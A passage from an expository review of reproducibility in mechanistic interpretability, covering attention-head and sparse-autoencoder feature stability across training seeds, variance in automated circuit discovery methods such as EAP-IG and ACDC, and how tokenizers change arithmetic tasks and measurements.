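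A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the scores across all 36 models, and the scores rose sharply between about 500 and 2,000 steps. In the larger models, the scores started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher peaks. The heads in the six-layer Pythia-14M tended to form in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others.

Correlations between the runs' learning curves averaged 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that start near zero and climb at about the same time will be strongly correlated, even if they differ in detail. The main evidence for regular development is the narrow range of starting times. Trott also points out that the study examined only the heads' attention, not their role in the model's predictions, so it establishes developmental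 but not functional correspondence.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested the function of attention heads in two Pythia models. They looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended more to the first word of such pairs as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. Head 2 gave that word an average attention weight of 0.76. But when the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mostly to "of", so it had been following the previous token. Head 1 still attended to "friendly".

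To test whether these heads mattered, they set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, which makes a head spread its attention evenly. They measured performance by how well the model's representations predicted human judgments of whether two uses of a word are related. The intact 14M model explained 15% of the variation in those judgments. Disabling the chosen heads lowered this figure by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the other two heads in the layer. The model has four heads per layer, so those two were the only same-layer controls. In the 410M model, the difference was about 0.1 points on average across layers, and there was none in the best-performing layer.

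These ablation results come from the standard release of each model. To repeat them under another seed, researchers would have to apply the same selection rule to the new model, ablate the heads it picks and see whether performance drops again. Ablating heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 again would be a mistake, because those numbers may belong to unrelated heads in the new model.

### The same algorithm in different parts

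Two models may use the same algorithm even if none of their components match. The clearest evidence comes from *A Toy Model of Universality*, in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, a family of tasks that includes addition on a clock face. A network can solve the clock task by turning each number into a rotation and combining the rotations, and several sets of rotation speeds work equally well.

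The team found that networks with different seeds all used an algorithm of this general type, but the rotations (or their equivalents in other groups) they used, and the order in which they learned them, varied from run to run. This supports weak universality, in which models draw on the same family of solutions, and counts against strong universality, in which they all arrive at the same one. Language is a much messier task, so it doesn't follow that language models share algorithms to the same degree.

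In 2024, Tigges and colleagues traced several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes, including one for the sentence about Mary and John. Different heads could take over a role during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Van der Wal and colleagues note that components such as induction heads and Name Mover Heads appeared in these models after 2 to 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size. These results mainly come from comparing checkpoints and sizes, not seeds, but they suggest that a description like "some heads detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one" is more likely to hold for a new model than a list of heads.

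Making the description more general whenever a comparison fails can make it uninformative. "Information about the names reaches the final position" would be true of any model that completes the sentence correctly, so we would learn nothing about how the models work from finding it in every seed. A claim of a shared algorithm is useful only if it rules out some other way of doing the task.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

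The same problem affects units that researchers construct themselves. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

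ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the long list, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction when active. Together, these directions form the dictionary. A feature might be active on percentage signs, or on adverbs like "often".

Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping most of z at zero. Traditional autoencoders enforce this sparsity with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of z's entries. A newer type, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries for each token.

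Like heads, features have no natural order, and shuffling them changes nothing as long as each feature keeps its own encoder and decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

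A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far higher than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The similarities also fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of features whose assigned partner was largely unrelated.

### Many features appear only once

In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared under both seeds, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features each. In Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% appeared under both seeds. They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

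Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when tested on new text. The feature it was paired with under the other seed had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a clear description is no evidence that another seed would produce the same feature. It also does not follow that a model lacks a concept because one dictionary has no feature for it.

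The overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and higher with longer training. TopK dictionaries overlapped less than those trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

A shared seed can also create agreement. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match sparse-autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with good results. The team that trained those autoencoders later told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised them all with the same seed. They had therefore started from identical random weights, and some of the agreement probably came from those weights rather than from the language model.

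A sparse autoencoder can score well overall and still learn different features when retrained with a new seed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues replaced GPT-2 small's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activations. This end-to-end autoencoder needed an average of 27.5 active features per token, compared with 69.4 for a standard autoencoder with about the same loss in prediction quality. But its features were quite different between two seeds, while the standard autoencoder's were similar.

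The end-to-end version is less constrained because many sets of features can lead to the same predictions by different routes through the later layers. When Braun and colleagues also penalized changes to the activations in those layers, the features became similar across seeds again. This version used 36.8 features per token, still far fewer than the standard one. Changing the seed also changed the text samples, but it did so for all three versions, so that can't easily explain the difference between them.

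### What happens when the experiment has 96 seeds

Comparing two seeds can show that a feature failed to reappear once, but not how often it would reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, and only the initial weights differed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original feature's. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

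On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. One-to-one matching doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues also tried it, with the Hungarian algorithm, and got almost the same matches. A figure like "30% of features are shared" is therefore specific to a model and a dictionary.

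The team also compared several types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. In the table, variance explained is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
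| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The TopK autoencoder with 80 active features and the JumpReLU one with 93 explain the same share of the variance, but the TopK one has three times as many unstable features. A researcher who reported only reconstruction quality would miss this difference. More training reduces the share of unstable features, but in the main setup that share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

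### How much the unstable features matter

Unstable features had little effect on their own. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Removing stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

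Stable and unstable features also responded to different kinds of text. A language model's descriptions of the unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group and 32.0% of the stable group. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the description alone with 88% accuracy.

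The features that carry most of a layer's signal are also the ones that reappear under a new seed, which helps researchers who want to explain most of what the layer does. Those searching for one particular feature have less assurance, because the behaviours that worry safety researchers may be rare, and rarely active features are less likely to reappear. An average over thousands of features is weak evidence about whether any particular one is stable.

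Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a control that autoencoder research often lacks. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's features could still score highly, but hardly any of the features were stable across seeds. Retraining with a new dictionary seed can therefore expose a meaningless set of features that would pass an interpretability test.

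### Is the shared space steadier than its parts?

If a feature fails to reappear, the new autoencoder may have missed the information that feature represented, or it may have divided the same information differently. For example, the directions east and north can describe any point in a plane, but so can north-east and north-west. Two autoencoders that learned different pairs would have no direction in common, even though both captured the whole plane.

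Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test whether this could make features unstable. It had 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time. The features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and often matched none of the 20 true directions, although the autoencoders did recover part of the plane.

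Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features occupy roughly 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, while the stable ones occupy about 80%. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable features captured those of other runs accurately, and almost as well as it captured its own. The small difference between runs is stronger evidence than the accuracy alone, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of the squared length of an average vector. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one dictionary also worked about as well on others. The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

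Bali and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare models trained with different seeds. CKA measures how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second model, and compares the two sets of similarities. By this measure, the residual stream was consistently more stable across seeds than the attention heads that write to it, which may help explain why models with different heads predict text about equally well.

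The stability of the heads is measured by cosine similarity between attention patterns, and the similarity of the residual streams by CKA, so the two sets of scores aren't interchangeable. CKA also ignores rotations of the whole space, so two residual streams can score highly even if no individual direction represents the same thing in both. Some similarity is inevitable because both models are given the same text, and prompts that share many words tend to produce similar activations in either model. CKA scores for two untrained models would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

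The PolyPythias results support the same conclusion but have a similar gap. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to recover seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places, and the probes did about equally well across most seeds. But each probe was trained on a single model, so it could learn whichever directions that model used. Similar scores therefore show that the models contain similar amounts of information, but not that they store it in the same directions.

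So the shared space is probably steadier than its parts in both cases, and the evidence is better for autoencoders because it compares subspaces from different runs on the same scale. But the shared space is also less informative. In the artificial dataset, the researchers knew that the plane contained 20 features because they had put them there. Someone who had only the plane couldn't tell whether it held 20 features or five. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some, but not all, of the 20 by grouping examples in which only one unstable feature was active.

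## Repeating circuit discovery on one fixed model

Researchers can analyse the same trained model twice and report two different circuits for the same task. The difference comes from the prompts they sampled or the settings of their analysis, not from the training seed, because the weights haven't changed.

### How software estimates a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit in GPT-2 small largely by hand. Researchers have since automated much of this work with software that treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and each edge connects one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

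Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery as a statistical estimate. The software starts by scoring every edge e on every clean prompt x, using a corrupted prompt x′ for comparison:

s(e, x) = m(x, with the edge's value taken from x′) − m(x)

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, so the score is the result of activation patching on a single edge. The software then averages each edge's scores over all prompts and applies a selection rule, such as keeping every edge whose average exceeds a threshold.

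An edge's average effect over the prompts in a dataset estimates its mean effect over all the prompts that could have been included. A published circuit therefore depends on the choice of clean prompts, corrupted prompts and selection rule as well as on the model.

Exact scores are usually too expensive. They take two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead estimates every edge's score from the gradient, or slope, at the edge's clean value:

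s(e, x) ≈ (value from x′ − value from x) · gradient at x

This is a first-order approximation, because it assumes the slope at the clean value stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. Suppose the logit difference is the square of an edge's value, and corruption lowers that value from 3 to 1. The true change is 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so EAP gives −2 × 6 = −12, which is 50% too large. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. In this example the average slope is 4, which gives the correct answer of −8. In a real model, moving the input changes many edges at once, so EAP-IG is still an approximation.

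The selection rule can turn small changes in score into different circuits. With a threshold of 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 on one sample of prompts and 0.099 on another is in the first circuit but not the second. Suppose 15 edges always score well above the threshold, and ten more are so close to it that each passes half the time. Two samples then give circuits of about 20 edges each, which share about 17.5 of the 22.5 edges found in either. Their Jaccard index is about 0.78, even though no edge's importance has changed much.

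### A hundred resamples of the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks: the name task, choosing a verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions.

To estimate the effect of sampling, the team used the bootstrap. This method draws prompts at random from the original dataset, returning each one before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts appear more than once, and in a large dataset about 37% of the original prompts don't appear at all. The team made 100 such datasets, ran circuit discovery on each and compared every pair of circuits. In separate tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

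The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges. The table gives the results by task and model.

| Task and model | Bootstrap resamples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
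| Names, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb form, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb form, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb form, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The three averages don't cover the same cases, because the team didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. For the five rows with all three figures, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between resampling and the other two tests is wider than in the published averages.

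That gap is puzzling because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, so the two should give similar results if the datasets are alike in size and content. The circuits' accuracy also differs. On the name task, the circuits from resampled data for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone shouldn't cause such a large difference. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise, but the datasets may also have differed in other ways.

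They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight rows passes, and that result looks suspicious. The reported divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's is exactly zero, which would make their answers identical, yet the circuit reportedly gave a different answer on 8% of prompts.

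The team also computed exact scores for GPT-2 small, to separate variation between prompts from approximation error. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. A score from one prompt is therefore unreliable, but if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. Most edges that score far from the threshold will then be classified correctly, and the instability will come mainly from edges near it.

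Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiable circuits. More prompts or exact scores would make unstable estimates agree. A circuit is non-identifiable when several circuits satisfy the same criteria equally well, so no amount of data could single out one of them as the mechanism. Resampling measures instability, and a low Jaccard index is compatible with either explanation.

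A stable estimate doesn't prove that a circuit is identifiable either. A fixed scoring method and selection rule would almost always return the same circuit if given unlimited prompts, but another method might return a different circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour equally well.

### Changing the settings instead of the prompts

Changing the discovery method sometimes produced circuits with hardly any edges in common. Méloux and colleagues ran discovery on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the median circuit. On the later-year task, the Jaccard index fell to 0.086 when they changed both how scores were combined and the replacement values. On the name task, it was 0.071 for a variant that averages the gradient at only the clean and corrupted inputs.

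These figures are less striking because the circuits were very small. Judging by the circuits' sizes, 0.086 means three shared edges out of 35, and 0.071 means one out of 14. On the later-year task, the two circuits differed from the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so they were about equally accurate despite sharing so few edges. On the name task, both differed from the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explains the behaviour well enough for the difference between them to mean much.

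The results for GPT-2 small are more reassuring. The team varied several settings at once on the later-year task and collected 330 circuits. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges (1.4%), and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can be low even if a circuit has a stable core.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested a much larger set of choices on the name task in GPT-2 small. The aim was to find out whether two competent analysts would write the same account of the model, for example in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale pre-registered the analysis by publishing the plan and the criteria for each conclusion before running the main experiment.

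The grid varied seven choices: the scoring method, the replacement values, the corrupted prompts, the measure of the circuit's quality, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the sampling seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

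The median Jaccard index between the circuits from two specifications was 0.04. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "mostly early layers, distributed" or "mostly late layers, sparse". The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the next most common was that it is mainly in late layers.

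| Choice that both analysts make the same way | Pairs with different statements | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Measure of circuit quality | 59.4% | 0.138 |
| Replacement values | 70.1% | 0.030 |
| Scoring method | 70.2% | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 0.025 |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% | 0.022 |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% | 0.008 |
| Sampling seed | 73.1% | 0.0009 |

The last row describes two analysts who share a sampling seed but may differ in the other six choices, so their statements could disagree for many other reasons. The row therefore doesn't show that the seed hardly matters. Measuring the seed's own effect would require varying only the seed and keeping the other six choices fixed. The statement is also much coarser than the circuit, because many edges can change without moving the largest share of the circuit from early to late layers.

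### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits in Mahale's grid range from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one. I calculate from the published counts for each size that one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs, so their index can't exceed 0.04. The median of 0.04 therefore mostly reflects the mixture of sizes, and it would be wrong to cite it as the typical overlap between two comparable circuits.

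Mahale reports that size also affects the statements and treats it as a major confound. Among circuits of the same size, the statement changed in 27.5% of pairs instead of 73.2%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, in 42.3% of pairs, so discovery finds something that random selection doesn't.

The lower figure also averages very different results across circuit sizes. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit led to the same statement, presumably because a circuit that large spans most of the model. At smaller sizes, which researchers usually want, the statement changed in 34% to 58% of pairs. Two defensible analyses of one model can therefore identify different layers even if they select the same number of edges.

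The study is also limited to one author, one model and one task. Mahale had pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M but hadn't yet run it. The rule for choosing circuits discarded 52% of specifications, including 78% of those that used sufficiency as the quality measure but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness. As a result, just over half of the remaining specifications use comprehensiveness, instead of a quarter as planned. The 73.2% describes this collection of analyses and isn't an estimate of how often two published studies would disagree.

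### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same computation. If a model can carry the same information along either of two routes, a method that looks for a small circuit may keep only one of them, and slightly different data can change which one it keeps.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this possibility with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, sampling three datasets from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four. This gave 75 circuits across the five models.

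The discovery method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set amount. Each removal affects the next test, so if either of two edges is enough to preserve the output, the method may remove the first and then keep the second.

In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The repeated datasets therefore show that most of the difference between circuits from different bands also appears within a single band. Someone who compared only circuits from different bands might have missed this and concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

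The circuits were also largely interchangeable between datasets from the same band, achieving 99.0% to 101.7% of their original accuracy when tested on another dataset. To look for specialisation, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three datasets for their condition, so most were products of a particular run and had no special connection with rare or common words.

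To check that the method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. A single token at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer memorised during training. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended mainly on attention heads and recall on feed-forward layers. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a small model designed to have them.

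The evidence for a single copying mechanism still has gaps. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. That is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits left out something the model needed for rare words. The team also chose copying because it involves only one mechanism, so the result shows that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism, but not that they usually do.

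### What agreement on individual prompts can show

Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. On the name task, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 60.3% of cases. But circuits with unrelated errors would have agreed almost as often, so Cohen's κ was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't equivalent versions of a single mechanism.

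This shows that the circuits aren't all interchangeable, but part of the reason is that many of them barely do the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. There is no reason to expect two circuits that are nearly guessing to agree. For the most accurate circuits, κ depends mainly on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts. Two circuits could use the same mechanism for every correct answer and still have a κ near zero if their errors came from different missing edges.

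Allowing for chance agreement also weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' own findings. In the four larger Pythia models, the circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy, and pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. Two circuits that accurate would agree 79% to 92% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so this result adds almost nothing to the evidence for a single mechanism.

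Their interventions are better evidence. In one experiment, they took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt with words from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target in at least 94% of cases. This result didn't depend on which edges ACDC had selected, and it shows that later layers can use the representation from either band, although the model could have produced that representation in more than one way.

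How researchers run a circuit can also make different circuits look equivalent. Some evaluations restore every output of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the discovery method rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Restoring only the selected edges is a much stricter test of whether two circuits do the same thing.

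### Two mechanisms in one average

Circuits can also differ because the model processes some prompts differently. Averaging scores across prompts hides this difference. An edge that scores 0.2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average as an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created this situation with tasks that included addition and remembering which object was in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of these two tasks separately and for an equal mixture of both, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit matches the full model's logit difference and 0 when it does no better than a fully ablated model.

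| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture was at least as faithful to each task as the circuit found for that task alone, so one would not suspect from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. The evidence is in its edges, 28% of which also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. Evidently neither task needed its full allowance of edges, so the circuit had room for both.

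Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens within what researchers regard as one task. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, complexity or type of content, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits remained faithful when exchanged. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did.

The seven pairs are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way result is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus some extra parts. Edge overlap would have sorted the pairs poorly, since the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

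Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their edge scores and finding a separate circuit for each group. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that circuits for the name task differ from prompt to prompt. The bootstrap may miss such differences. If a dataset contains prompts that use two different mechanisms in fixed proportions, every large resample will include both kinds, and the combined circuit may be stable.

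### Stable circuits that aren't specific to the task

A circuit may also be stable because it consists of parts that the model needs for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, then kept the components selected for at least half the prompts.

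With EAP-IG, this shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual prompt. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

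The results reversed when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit, but the shared circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt. On one model, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like those made of neurons. A high stability score may therefore partly result from choosing coarse units.

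In a possible example from Méloux and colleagues' results, the edge from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84% of GPT-2 small's circuits for the later-year task. Head 9.9 is one of the Name Mover Heads, but the later-year task doesn't require a name as the answer. The head may copy or promote many kinds of token, or it may do something different on this task, and its reliable appearance in the circuit doesn't establish which.

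Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal for passing credit back through the model. Circuits found by RelP and EAP-IG for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A researcher who found one circuit with EAP-IG and another with RelP could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

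### Building a more stable circuit

The simplest way to stabilise a circuit is to repeat the discovery and keep the edges that most runs select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues combined their three datasets by majority vote, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. They recommend at least three repetitions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

Keeping only the edges found in every run can remove edges that are necessary for the computation. If a model has three equivalent routes and each run keeps one at random, probably no route will appear in every run. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. Even a majority rule would probably fail in the three-route example, since each route would appear in only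 about a third of the runs.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) directly addresses circuit stability in vision models. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and finds that the edges vary more than the vectors built from them. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the shared space of sparse autoencoders was more stable than the individual features. A stable vector may be enough for steering alone, but it doesn't make any particular edge a better explanation of how the model works.

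### Telling the explanations apart

If sampling noise is the cause, circuits from independent datasets should become more alike as the datasets grow, with all other settings fixed. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap figures are for datasets of a fixed size, so they can't show whether the overlap would approach 1 with more prompts. If the cause is error in EAP's approximation, replacing EAP with exact patching should make the circuits agree. Only the edges near the threshold would need exact patching, and there are far fewer of them than the full 32,491.

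To test for redundancy, researchers need two circuits of similar size that both reproduce the model's behaviour and share few edges. They should run each circuit on the other's prompts and then remove edges from the full model. If the model still works after losing the edges unique to either circuit, but fails after losing both sets, it probably has two routes that can replace each other. If it still works without both sets, those edges were unnecessary or a third route is compensating. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their models contain several independent routes, and that doing so would require targeted ablation of more than one circuit.

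If a model uses separate mechanisms for different groups of prompts, the circuit found on each group should fail on the others, even when the circuits are the same size. This failure should persist with larger datasets and exact scores. The evidence would be stronger still if ablating one group of components damaged only one group of prompts, as it did in the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules.

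## How the tokenizer changes the task, the mechanism and the measurement

A trained model has one tokenizer, so researchers who compare circuits within a single model can ignore it. The tokenizer starts to matter when they compare two models or reuse a test designed for another model, because a different tokenizer can change both the task a sentence poses and what a measurement captures.

### One answer in one step or three

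Llama 3 and Gemma 2 tokenize the sum 347 + 231 = 578 differently. Llama 3 has a token for every number up to 999, so it reads four tokens (347, +, 231 and =) and has to produce 578 in a single step. Gemma 2 has tokens only for single digits, so it reads eight tokens and writes 5, 7 and 8 one at a time. At each step it can use the digits it has already written.

Random guessing would succeed once in 1,000 tries in both cases, but the training loss differs. It depends on the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If that token is 578, confidently predicting 579 gets the same penalty as confidently predicting 102, even though 579 has two digits right. With digit tokens, each digit has its own loss, so training rewards every correct digit.

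The tokenizer also determines where researchers should look for a mechanism. In Llama 3, a head at the "=" position can contribute directly to any digit of the answer, and the logit difference between 578 and 579 isolates the units digit. In Gemma 2, the "=" position predicts only the 5. The model predicts the units digit two positions later, so no head at "=" contributes directly to it. Someone who applied the Llama test to Gemma might conclude that Gemma has no heads for the units digit, when those heads are active at a different position.

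Singh and Strouse showed in 2024 how much the way numbers are split into tokens can affect arithmetic. They asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits. Both models' tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, but commas force them to group from the right, because no token contains both digits and a comma. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well. Separators that kept the grouping from the left didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from the extra tokens.

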